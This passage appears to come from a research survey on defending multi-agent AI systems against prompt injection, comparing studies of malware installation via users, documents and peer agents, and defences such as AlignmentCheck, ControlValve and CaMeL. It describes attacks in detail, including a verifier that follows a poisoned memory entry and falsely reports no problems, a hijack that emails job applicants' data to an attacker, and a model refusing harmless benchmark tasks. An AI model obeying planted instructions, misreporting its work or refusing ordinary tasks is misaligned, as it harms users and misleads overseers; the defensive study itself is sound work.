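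A verifier with permission to change files can also cause damage itself. In an OpenCode run with GPT-5.6-Luna as orchestrator, the first worker correctly made one file read-only. The verifier then followed a poisoned memory entry, gave every user permission to change a configuration file, and reported that it had found no problems.

### The same malware by three routes

Workers also have to decide whether to obey other agents. The malware experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues tested this on models released between November 2024 and July 2025, so its results describe older models. The latest version of the paper, from May 2026, gives enough detail to reassess its finding that every model obeyed another agent.

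They built three small applications. In the first, an attacker typed the request to an agent that could run terminal commands. In the second, an innocent user asked a question, and the agent retrieved a document with the request hidden in tiny white text. In the third, the agent that read the document had no terminal and passed the command to a second agent that did.

The researchers made six prompts by combining each of three versions of the command with each of two manipulative messages. They tried each prompt up to three times and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt installed the malware. Under this rule, the published totals for the three routes were 17, 15 and 18 of the 18 models. These totals don't show how many of the six prompts worked on each model.

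| Model | From a user | From a document | From another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| GPT-4o | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Across all 18 models, about three-quarters of the prompts worked when the user gave them directly, just under 60% when they came through a document, and a little over 80% when they came through another agent. The gap between the agent route and the other two was largest for the models that best resisted those two. Some weaker models, such as DeepSeek-R1, obeyed the user more often than the agent.

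Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply weaker safety rules to other agents. But the first agent removed warning signs such as "IGNORE EVERYTHING YOU KNOW" from the manipulative messages and passed only the bare command to the second agent. The second agent's instructions also described it as a helper that other agents call on. It may have complied because the request looked less suspicious, whoever sent it. Separating the two explanations would require a user to send the same bare command, which did not happen in any of the three applications.

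A follow-up test showed that the available tools affect which attacks work. The researchers gave three of the models a tool meant only for running ping, which checks a network connection. A direct request or a poisoned document could still get the malware command through by attaching it to the network address. Sending the command through another agent failed on all three models, because the second agent extracted the address and ignored the rest. That method worked again when the tool was the Linux program find, which can run other commands.

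The closest 2026 experiment, Syed and Yasaei's *Same Payload, Different Channel*, has no second agent but controls the wording more tightly. It placed identical malicious text in a user's message, a tool's description or a tool's output, and tested ten open-weight models (models anyone can download). Among the five models built for agent work, the user's message was the more effective route by 11.6 percentage points when both routes were tested with the same tools and scoring rule. An earlier comparison had put tools ahead by 16.5 points, but it gave the models no tools to misuse in the user-message test. Lupinacci and colleagues gave every agent that ran the malware a terminal, so wording is the main difference their comparison leaves uncontrolled.

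### Why a model might defer

The harness may be part of the explanation, since a worker often receives its orchestrator's instruction as if it were a user's message. Syed and Yasaei found that most models follow user messages more readily than tool text, so an agent that seems to trust another agent may sometimes be obeying an instruction it wrongly attributes to the user. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes a reviewer in the coding agent Codex that recognised that a script would download and run an outside program, but approved it because the user appeared to have requested it.

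Group labels alone can affect whether a model accepts its peers' answer. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models a question along with the same wrong answer from seven peers. Without labels, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. This rose to 16.7% when the peers were labeled as members of the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they were labeled as members of another. Even a meaningless division into blue and green groups changed the results. When the groups were model families, the increase for the model's own group was not statistically significant.

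One correct peer from outside the group raised agreement with a wrong in-group majority to 21.4%. This seems to conflict with the TrustFork result, which favours corrections from another family. But the tests differ considerably, because the models in Soffer and colleagues' main experiment answered without reasoning first, and TrustFork's workers could support a correction with evidence from the files.

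Alternatively, models may spot bad advice but fail to use that knowledge. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports that malicious advisers swayed six frontier models, even though the models could assess the advisers' intentions when asked. Lupinacci and colleagues suggest that safety training covers conversations with people but neglects those between agents. They did not test this, and their results would look much the same if the missing warning signs were the cause instead.

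Agents do not always defer to their peers. In the three-agent teams studied in *The Troy Moment* (2026), they typically rechecked a peer's claim before acting on it.

### Better training, or no names

Asking a model to reason before it answers is an easy partial remedy. In the experiments by Soffer and colleagues, it cut agreement with an unlabelled wrong majority from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the effect of group labels.

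*Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) proposes a more structured method. The model first estimates each peer's reliability from its past answers, without seeing the current question, and only then weighs the new answers. A track record is better evidence of ordinary competence than a brand name. It is less useful against injection, because a worker with a perfect record can still read a hostile page and follow the instructions in it.

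Withholding the workers' identities is a simpler defence. Mao and colleagues tested it with Minimax-M3 as the orchestrator, along with two other defences. One proved that the identity labels were true, and the other required a read-only check before every file change. Hiding identities improved 20 of 24 scores but did little to reduce the harm that remained at the end.

| Harness | No defence | Identities hidden | Identities attested | Check before each change |
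|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Hiding identities barely changed the score for identity-based authority, which was already low. The clearest benefit was that orchestrators recognised risks more often, though the experiment does not show why.

Attestation made the final harm worse in all three harnesses, though only slightly in OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues think a verified label makes a risky worker more credible. Attestation can stop an attacker from passing one model off as another, but it doesn't reveal what the worker has read or its private instructions.

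## Checking the messages between agents: LlamaFirewall and ControlValve

A system can check whether each call between agents helps with the user's task before the call runs. This is a more direct defence than verifying a worker's identity. The checker can compare the call with the user's request, which comes from a trusted source. A language model can make that comparison even when nobody has written a rule for the situation.

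Meta's AlignmentCheck works this way. It is part of LlamaFirewall, an open-source toolkit that Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) present as a "final layer of defense" for AI agents.

### What AlignmentCheck reads and what it can stop

Meta's *LlamaFirewall Architecture* describes the toolkit as a policy engine that runs several scanners at different points in an agent's work. PromptGuard 2, a small classifier, scans incoming text for known kinds of injection. CodeShield applies fixed rules to the code an agent writes. AlignmentCheck is meant to catch injections that look harmless on their own but pull the agent away from its task.

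According to Meta's *AlignmentCheck*, the scanner reads the whole execution trace, including the agent's reasoning. It prompts a language model, using a few worked examples, to compare the agent's actions with the user's stated objective. The model writes an observation, its reasoning and a true-or-false conclusion. In Meta's *Alignment Check Scanner Tutorial*, one agent books an appointment and sends a confirmation email, as the user asked, then tries to attach a malicious file. The scanner gives this a risk score of 1 and refers it to a person. Another agent rereads the user's latest message before looking up a code repository, and the scanner lets it continue.

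The scanner only returns a verdict, so the developer's program has to act on it. An example on the toolkit's PyPI page, *LlamaFirewall*, runs AlignmentCheck on a finished conversation in which the agent has already booked a flight. A scan at that point is useful for an audit but too late to prevent the booking. To stop a bad call, the program must hold every call until the verdict arrives.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against attacks, attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time without LlamaFirewall and 1.7% with the full toolkit, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. On a private dataset, AlignmentCheck alone caught 83% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless cases. If each attempt has a 17% chance of getting past it, an attacker with ten independent attempts has an 84% chance of succeeding at least once, so AlignmentCheck is useful as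 one layer of defense but weak as the last one. Chennabasappa and colleagues call the alignment checks "still experimental", although Meta uses LlamaFirewall in production.

### The trouble with "related to the task"

In *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) showed that hijacking attacks can evade such checks even when advanced language models run the checks. Three of the four researchers had carried out the original hijacking study. The team argues that safety and usefulness fundamentally conflict in multi-agent systems, and that two features of alignment checks worsen the conflict.

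The conflict comes from the way orchestrators recover from errors. Suppose the user never mentioned running code, but the mail worker reports that the caterer's invoice is in an unusual format that only the code executor can open. An orchestrator that never goes beyond the literal request will fail at many ordinary tasks, but one that uses the code executor here will also use it when a stranger wrote the report. A checker placed between the two agents has the same problem, because a legitimate request and a hijacked one can have identical wording.

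One of the two features is a loose definition of alignment. A call passes the checks if it is "related to" the user's objective and "likely to further" it. Running a program to open the invoice meets both conditions, which concern the call's purpose. The danger comes from who suggested the call and what the program will do, and the conditions don't cover either. A stricter test, such as whether the user asked for this step, would stop the attack but would also prevent much of the recovery that makes an orchestrator useful.

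The definition can be loose in practice. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a similar model-based check that runs before each tool call and again on the tool's output, and is designed not to flag "Related actions that help accomplish the goal". On 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of them misaligned, the default model caught 98.6% of the misaligned ones at a false-positive rate of 1%. But the published examples are easy to spot, such as an agent looking up bank accounts while scheduling a meeting, or wiring money in answer to a question about the weather. A hijacked call comes with a reason that ties it to the task, so the high score is weak evidence of how often the check would catch one.

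The other feature is that the checker sees only part of what happened. If it reads only the message to the code executor, it sees a request to open an invoice, but not that the invoice itself prompted the request. AlignmentCheck sees more because it reads the whole trace, but a trace contains what the agents reported, which may leave out the contents of a file or the author of an error message. In the personnel-database test by Naik and colleagues, the database worker's paraphrase hid the purpose of the planted instruction from the orchestrator, and would also have hidden it from a checker reading the same messages. *SoK* (2026), a survey of 197 works on multi-agent security, states more generally that a defence cannot reliably detect a failure when it cannot observe the interaction that matters.

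Giving the checker more to read helps with this but exposes it to more of the attacker's text. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) makes this criticism of TaskShield, which also asks a model whether actions fit the task. The checking model remains open to attacks that adapt to it.

"Fundamentally" is too strong a word for narrow tasks. Paying a caterer takes two worker agents in a predictable order, so a strict limit on which agents may run hardly restricts the user. The conflict is much greater when a user asks the system to find and fix a bug, because nobody knows at the start which tools the job will need.

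### ControlValve: deciding the calls in advance

Jha and colleagues' alternative, ControlValve, makes most of the decision before an agent reads anything suspicious. It borrows from control-flow integrity, a protection for conventional software in which engineers work out in advance which jumps between parts of a program are legitimate, and the computer blocks any other jump while the program runs. ControlValve does the same with calls between agents. It also applies the principle of least privilege, which gives each component only the access its job requires.

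*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) sets out the procedure in two stages, which break down as follows:

1. Before the agents start work, a language model writes a control-flow graph from trusted information. The graph contains the permitted calls between agents.
2. For each permitted call, a model also writes a rule in ordinary language that gives the conditions for making it. It does this without worked examples.
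3. During the run, ordinary code compares each proposed call with the graph and blocks any call that is missing from it.
4. If the call is in the graph, a language model judges whether its content and context satisfy the rule.
5. The call runs only if it passes both checks.

For the caterer's payment, the graph might allow the orchestrator to call only the mail worker and the payment worker. The rule for the payment worker might permit one payment of up to 500 euros to the caterer.

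| Proposed call | Graph check (code) | Rule check (model) |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mail worker to find the invoice | Passes | Should pass |
| Ask the code executor to open an attachment | Blocked | Not reached |
| Ask the payment worker to send 900 euros | Passes | Should fail, since the limit is 500 |
| Ask the payment worker to send 430 euros to a planted account number | Passes | Fails only if the model can tell that the account is wrong |

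If every call goes through the check, an attack that needs a call outside the graph fails however persuasive its text is, but one that needs only permitted calls succeeds whenever the judging model makes a mistake. The question given to that model is narrower than AlignmentCheck's. It is harder for an attacker to mislead the model about "Is this one payment to the caterer of no more than 500 euros?" than about "Does this further the user's goal?"

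The planted account number shows why the graph alone is not enough. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) observes that fixed controls without context can keep an agent away from an unapproved destination but cannot stop it from sending too much information to an approved one. ControlValve's written rules are meant to cover that gap, but they depend on a model's judgment. Code could exactly enforce some of them, such as the 500-euro limit, so the model would only have to judge whether the payee is the caterer.

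A related design, Conseca, does use code for enforcement. A model writes a policy from trusted context, and a program applies it to each action. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* objects that a language model used to protect another is open to the same class of attacks. That seems too harsh where the policy-writing model reads only trusted text, as it does in *Trident*. A bad policy is the more realistic danger. The main criticism of ControlValve in *Extending the Formalism* is that the model may write rules that are too permissive, which an attacker could exploit throughout the task without having to fool the planner.

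The graph also protects some tasks much better than others. If the user asks for a summary of a file, the planner can leave the code executor out of the graph, which blocks the basic attack on AutoGen and CrewAI. But running a project's tests requires the code executor, and then the rule and its judge are the only part of ControlValve that can stop a planted program from running on the user's computer.

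Security conflicts with usefulness again when plans change. A mailbox may really be locked, and the worker that could get around the problem may be missing from the graph. The system can then fail the task or revise the graph. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that new agents and legitimate replanning both require a controlled way to revise the graph and rules, with a record of where each change came from. Without that control, an attacker could use an error message in an email to prompt the revision and regain the influence that ControlValve was built to remove. The survey also notes that harmful influence can reach an agent through shared memory without passing through a call that ControlValve checks. One example is the preference Trail of Bits planted for running any code the worker finds.

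### The same score from different defences

An attack success rate does not show whether code stopped the attacks or a model happened to refuse them. Yin (2026), in *The Same Zero*, tested this difference on a single agent, using 30 malicious scenarios and 20 harmless ones. An attack counted only if it changed something, such as a payment ledger or an email outbox.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
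|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 100% |
| Prompt telling the model to ignore outside instructions | 0% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 20.0% | 100% |
| Recorded confirmation required for risky tools | 0% | 100% |
| Fixed limits on what tools may act on | 6.7% | 100% |

The prompt and the confirmation requirement both stopped every attack, but the prompt also stopped all the useful work. When an attacker rewrote failed attempts over three rounds, the model subject to the confirmation requirement proposed the harmful action in 53% of cases, and the code blocked it each time. With the prompt, safety still depended on the model refusing to complete the action.

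Fixed limits on tools were less reliable than the confirmation requirement because the limits still allowed some harmful actions. The success rate of attacks against them rose to 30% over seven rounds of rewriting. ControlValve's graph should have the same weakness, since an attacker who cannot leave the permitted paths will look for harmful actions on those paths.

Yin wrote all four defences and built the test environment, which is a reason for some caution about the perfect scores. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, a more independent test, the confirmation requirement and the tool limits together reduced the attack success rate from 4.3% to 0.5%, and task completion fell by 6.9 percentage points.

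### Four defences in a six-agent system

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy test a broader combination of defences on several agents. They built a system that analyses financial documents, with an orchestrator and five workers for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They attacked it in 14 ways, using 50 malicious inputs for each, and then added four defences.

- **Message signing** attaches a cryptographic signature and a provenance record to every message between agents. Receiving agents quarantine unsigned messages.
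- **Sanitisation** checks each message's format and length with fixed rules, and a trained classifier looks for instructions hidden in data.
- **Privilege limits** give each agent access only to the tools for its role. A gateway outside the models enforces them.
- **Anomaly detection** compares the flow of messages with an expected graph and flags unusual recipients, volumes or content.

Signing and privilege limits are deterministic, and sanitisation is partly deterministic. Anomaly detection combines a fixed graph, much like ControlValve's, with looser judgements about what looks unusual.

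The table gives the attack success rate with each defence alone and with all four together. The last column averages the published category rates, weighted by the number of attack types in each.

| Defence | User input | Tool output | Messages between agents | Orchestrator manipulation | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
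| Sanitisation | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
| Privilege limits | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Paul and Nandy report a headline figure of 4.2% for the four together, but the weighting that produces their 31.2% baseline gives 3.2%. Either figure is a large reduction from that baseline.

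Sanitisation lowered the overall rate most. Privilege limits lowered it least, because many attacks, such as corrupting an analysis, need no forbidden tool. But privilege limits offer the firmest guarantee, since even a fully compromised agent cannot call a tool that the gateway denies it. In the tests, they blocked every attempt to gain extra privileges.

The result for message signing is harder to explain. Paul and Nandy say that injected instructions cannot forge a valid signature. But their attacker only plants text in documents and tool results, so a manipulated worker would pass the instruction on under its own valid signature. Google's repository had this problem when its sorting agent posted an outsider's command from a trusted account. If signing really cut these attacks from 31% to 2.8%, the provenance record probably accounted for much of the reduction, by showing that a message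 drew on untrusted content or came through the wrong chain of agents.

The anomaly detector runs asynchronously, so agents act without waiting for its result. Paul and Nandy report that it catches 84% of attempts to manipulate the orchestrator before they spread, but a fast action such as a payment could finish before the detector flags it. ControlValve makes each call wait until its graph check is done, which avoids this problem.

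These results support the claim that the defences cover different routes more strongly than they support expecting 4.2% in another system. The same two people designed the system, the attacks and the defences, and the models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) date from 2024. For each type of attack, the baseline is the highest rate among the three models, so it overstates the risk for a typical model. The attack inputs were fixed, and had been refined to get past the prompt instructions but not the four new defences. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that adaptive attackers may do better, as Xu and colleagues' tuned attack did against Claude Opus 4.7.

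*SoK* found that benchmarks count different events as a successful attack, so their rates cannot be compared directly. The combination's 4.2% therefore does not mean that it is weaker than LlamaFirewall, which had a rate of 1.7% on AgentDojo.

Paul and Nandy measured the added delay, about 225 milliseconds for a job with 15 messages, but they did not measure the share of ordinary jobs that the protected system still completed. The sanitiser's classifier has a false-positive rate of 2.3%. If that rate applies to each message independently, about 29% of harmless 15-message jobs would have at least one message wrongly flagged.

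## Keeping instructions apart from data: CaMeL and multi-CaMeL

ControlValve still relies on a language model to judge the content of each permitted call, and an attacker may have written some of that content. A stricter design keeps outside text away from every model that can choose an action. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, does this for a single agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues show that the protection can fail when several CaMeL agents work together, and propose an extension called multi-CaMeL.

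### A planner that never reads the mail

CaMeL builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which divides an assistant into two models and an ordinary program called the controller. The privileged model reads the user's request and chooses which tools to call, but never sees an email or a web page. The quarantined model reads that material but has no tools. The controller runs the tools and refers to their results by placeholder names.

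Suppose the user wants a summary of the latest email. The controller fetches the email, stores it as $VAR1 and passes only that name to the privileged model. The privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it as $VAR2. The privileged model then sends the controller a command to display $VAR2. A hostile email can corrupt the summary, but its text cannot reach the privileged model, which has access to the tools.

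Willison called this solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and one leak of untrusted text to the privileged model would defeat its protection. He also warned against feeding one model's output into another model's prompt, which is what an orchestrator and its workers normally do.

The pattern also leaves the caterer's payment open to attack, because the account number still comes from the invoice. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits the DeepMind researchers with finding this flaw.

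In CaMeL, the privileged model acts as a planner. It writes a whole program, in a restricted form of Python, before any untrusted text arrives. For the caterer, the program might look like this:

```
mail    = find_email("caterer invoice")
amount  = ask_quarantined("What amount is due?", mail)
account = ask_quarantined("Which account should be paid?", mail)
pay(amount, account)
```

A special interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its source and who may read it. The DeepMind researchers call these tags capabilities, though they describe a piece of data rather than grant access to a file, as Hardy's did. A value inherits the tags of whatever it came from, so `account` is untrusted because `mail` was.

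Before each tool call, the interpreter consults a security policy. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a policy is a Python function that inspects the call and its arguments, then allows or denies the call and gives a reason. The policy for `pay` could allow payments to accounts the user already trusts and ask the user about any others.

No language model takes part in this enforcement, so an attacker has no model to manipulate there. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives the original results on AgentDojo. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens. None of the attacks that CaMeL aims to stop succeeded.

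### Control-flow integrity for a whole system

Peters-Gill and colleagues ask whether this protection survives when agents call one another. They define a hierarchical agent-as-tool system as a triple M = (A, H, T):

- A is the set of agents, A₀ to Aₙ.
- H is a tree with A₀ at its root. A link from Aᵢ to Aⱼ means that Aᵢ can call Aⱼ as if it were a tool.
- T is the set of all ordinary tools. Each agent Aᵢ has its own share of them, Tᵢ.

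Only A₀ interacts with the user. Every other agent has exactly one parent and treats the parent's message as its user's instruction. The simplest case is an orchestrator with a single layer of workers, but a worker can also have workers of its own.

A control-flow plan is a program, written in advance, that determines which tools run and in what order for any results the tools might return. An agent or a system has control-flow integrity if its execution stays within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. It is "CaMeL-secure" under a policy S if it has control-flow integrity and S applies to every tool call in the system.

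This definition still allows untrusted data to influence what happens. A planner might write a program that pays an invoice if it is below 500 euros and otherwise asks the user. The amount on the invoice then determines which branch runs, so a false invoice can trigger the wrong one. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this branch steering. It does not violate control-flow integrity, because the planner wrote both branches.

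### How a database entry became an instruction

Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system from three CaMeL agents: an orchestrator, a database worker that can run queries, and a notification worker that can send emails and Slack messages. Every agent used GPT-5.2 as both planner and quarantined model, and none had security policies. The user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all the job applicants. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to send the applicants' details to ruth@email.com.

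1. The orchestrator's planner reads the user's request. Its program gets the data from the database worker, has the quarantined model summarise it and sends the summary to the notification worker.
2. The database worker's planner reads the orchestrator's request and writes a single query. The planted instruction comes back with the applicant data, but no planner has seen it.
3. The orchestrator's program inserts the summary into a sentence that begins "Send this summary to Julie via Slack".
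4. The notification worker receives that sentence as its user's instruction. Its planner reads all of it, including the planted instruction, and writes a program that messages Julie and then emails Ruth.

The orchestrator and the database worker ran the same programs with or without the planted instruction. Only the notification worker's program changed, and its planner had read nothing except what its "user" sent. The system therefore lacked control-flow integrity even though each agent had it. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because text that one agent treats as untrusted becomes trusted when it passes to the next. The result is the same kind of control-flow hijacking that Triedman and colleagues demonstrated on AutoGen and CrewAI.

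Adding policies to each agent might not have been enough. The notification worker has no record that Ruth's address came from the database, so a rule that checks an address's source would treat it as coming from the user. A fixed list of approved recipients would still have stopped the email.

Protecting each agent separately does block some attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues repeated Naik and colleagues' attack on a personnel database with CaMeL on every agent. That attack requires the database worker to fetch private records that the user never requested, and a planner that has not read the planted text has no reason to include such a query. The attack failed in all five trials, and the system still answered every harmless question correctly.

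Five trials are very few for an attack that often fails even without a defence. In the original study, it succeeded against an undefended GPT-4.1 system about once in every 17 to 56 queries. Even at the higher rate, five undefended trials would produce no successes about 74% of the time. The argument about the missing query is much better evidence than the count of successes.

### Two agents are enough

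The job-applicant attack is an example of a more general result. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that a system with more than one agent and any tool that returns untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity, even if every agent in it has that property. Securing each agent individually therefore secures the system only in trivial cases, such as when the system has a single agent or never reads untrusted data.

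The proof relies on what the researchers call a mild expressivity assumption, which has two parts:

- For any agent and any of its tools, some instruction makes the agent call the tool and return the result.
- For any agent and any two of its tools, some instruction makes the agent call one and then call the other with an input that depends on the first result. The two tools can be the same one, and either can be another agent.

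If the agent whose tool returns untrusted data has a worker below it, some request will make the agent read that data and then write the worker an instruction based on it. The worker's plan then depends on untrusted text, as the notification worker's plan did.

If the agent has no worker, it must have a parent. A request can make the parent ask the agent for the data, then call it again with an instruction based on the answer. In the second call, the agent receives as a command the text it had safely handled as data.

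Ordinary requests, such as "Find the caterer's message and have the payment worker deal with it", easily fit the assumption. But "depends" has to mean that the returned text itself can enter the next instruction. If the text only selected between two instructions the planner had already written, that would be branch steering, which the definition permits.

The result also concerns what can happen under some request and doesn't indicate how often it will. It does suggest a remedy, because the proof need not apply to a system whose agents cannot put untrusted text into one another's instructions.

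### A separate channel for data

Multi-CaMeL imposes that restriction. When one agent calls another, it fills in two fields. The `message` field holds an instruction in ordinary language, which the receiving planner reads. The `variables` field holds named values, which the planner can use in its program without seeing them.

In the job-applicant task, the message could be "Send the content to the recipient on Slack", with the variable `recipient` set to "Julie" and `content` set to the summary. The notification worker's planner would write a program that retrieves both values and passes them to the Slack tool. The planted instruction would appear in Julie's Slack message as strange text, and no agent would email Ruth.

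The interpreter ensures that the message does not depend on any tool's output and that values in the data channel keep their tags as they pass between agents. The rule about messages is enough for control-flow integrity. Each worker's plan then depends only on trusted text, so one could in principle replace every call to a worker with that worker's plan and get one large plan that depends only on the user's request. The rule about tags lets a policy detect an untrusted address several agents after it entered the system.

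That argument requires the interpreter to track dependencies correctly, which CaMeL's interpreter does not always do. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe a program that changes a variable only when a condition is true. When the condition is false, the interpreter skips the change and leaves the variable's tags alone, even though the unchanged value reveals that the condition was false. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits this fault.

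Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into a string of text can make the result count as trusted. The orchestrator built its message to the notification worker this way. Peters-Gill and colleagues don't discuss this fault, so it is unclear whether their interpreter corrects it. They also instruct the planners to put tool results in the data channel. When a planner obeys, the run doesn't show whether the interpreter would have caught a violation.

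The guarantee is also limited to trees. It does not cover agents that share a memory, exchange messages as equals or keep a history of earlier calls.

### Nine successful attacks become none

To measure the effect, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo into a multi-agent benchmark called MultiAgentDojo. It keeps the original 97 user tasks and 35 attack goals, which cover office work, banking, Slack and travel. In each area, the researchers divided the tools among two to four workers and added an orchestrator. Without any defence, the five models they tested completed an average of 71.7% of tasks on MultiAgentDojo, compared with 71.0% on AgentDojo.

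Combining the tasks with the attack goals produced 949 attacked runs for each model in each set-up. The table shows how many of the attacks succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
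| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from putting CaMeL on each agent. The remaining 0.2% amounts to about nine successful attacks in 4,745 runs, five against GPT-4.1 and four against Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of them involved boundary laundering, which is the best evidence that multi-CaMeL removed them for the intended reason. If the two set-ups were equally vulnerable, the chance that all nine successes would occur in the one without multi-CaMeL would be only about 1 in 500. That figure assumes the runs are independent, but many share a task.

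Zero successes in 949 runs is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4% for each model. More importantly, the attacks came from a fixed benchmark designed for single agents, and none targeted the boundary between agents. The 0.2% may therefore greatly understate the danger of protecting each agent separately. Someone who knows how the orchestrator phrases its messages could tailor text to that phrasing, much as the researchers did with the job applicants.

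The zero has a similar limitation. Narisetty and colleagues point out that attackers broke twelve earlier defences by adapting to them, although most of those defences had reported almost no successful attacks on fixed tests. Most of the adapted attacks succeeded over 90% of the time. Those defences relied on a model's behaviour, and some evidence suggests that enforcement by code holds up better.

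Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a system that checks tool calls against rules in code but lets a model update the rules. Progent cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack aimed at the model that updates the rules succeeded 2.6% of the time. They tested only one small model and one attack template, and the template may have been weak. Their company also builds security tools on the same principle.

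The main support for multi-CaMeL is therefore the argument about its two channels. The benchmark shows that the implementation worked against a known set of attacks.

### What the protection costs

Each system completed a considerably smaller share of ordinary tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this on MultiAgentDojo without attacks and on AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator and four workers answer questions about industrial equipment. For example, one task is to identify which sensors on a particular chiller could reveal an overheating compressor. The researchers excluded 29 of AssetOpsBench's 141 tasks because the necessary data did not exist.

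| Model | MultiAgentDojo: none | Each agent | Multi-CaMeL | AssetOpsBench: none | Each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

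Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks in MultiAgentDojo, perhaps because it recognised a security benchmark, and this partly explains its low scores. Of the 45 tasks with no refusals, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call the further drop in task completion under multi-CaMeL modest. That fits the AssetOpsBench results, where moving from CaMeL on each agent to multi-CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 3.2 percentage points. On MultiAgentDojo, however, the average drop was 8.7 points, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each lost more than a third of the tasks they had completed with CaMeL on each agent.

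Those are also the only two models for which multi-CaMeL stopped any additional attacks. For the stronger models, the penalty from the extra step was smaller, but CaMeL on each agent had already reduced successful attacks to zero. Any further protection that multi-CaMeL gives a strong model would therefore be against attacks that this benchmark does not contain.

Most of the failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data, so it could not add a step when a result required one. It also needed the format of each tool's output in advance, so the researchers added the formats to all the tool descriptions. On AssetOpsBench, some workers could not find the requested data and returned figures for a different machine or period, which the orchestrator's program then used without detecting the error.

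Better planners should avoid some of these failures. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only six AgentDojo tasks that require new planning partway through. GPT-4.1 completed about 39 fewer MultiAgentDojo tasks when each agent had CaMeL, so most of that drop probably came from weak programs for tasks a better planner could have handled.

Open-ended work is harder for CaMeL. *AgentDyn* has 60 tasks that all require replanning and contain useful instructions from outsiders, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. Undefended agents running on three commercial models completed 52% to 60% of the tasks. CaMeL completed none, and no attacks succeeded against it. DRIFT, a defence that can revise its plan under supervision, completed 30% to 37% with the same models and let through up to 3.1% of attacks.

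### Bad plans, missing policies and false data

CaMeL keeps hostile text away from the planner but still lets the planner decide what to do. If the planner misunderstands the request or pursues an aim of its own, the interpreter will run its program as long as the policies allow each step. CaMeL also trusts the user's request. As Willison warned in 2023, an attacker who tricks the user into pasting text into a request can bypass the separation entirely.

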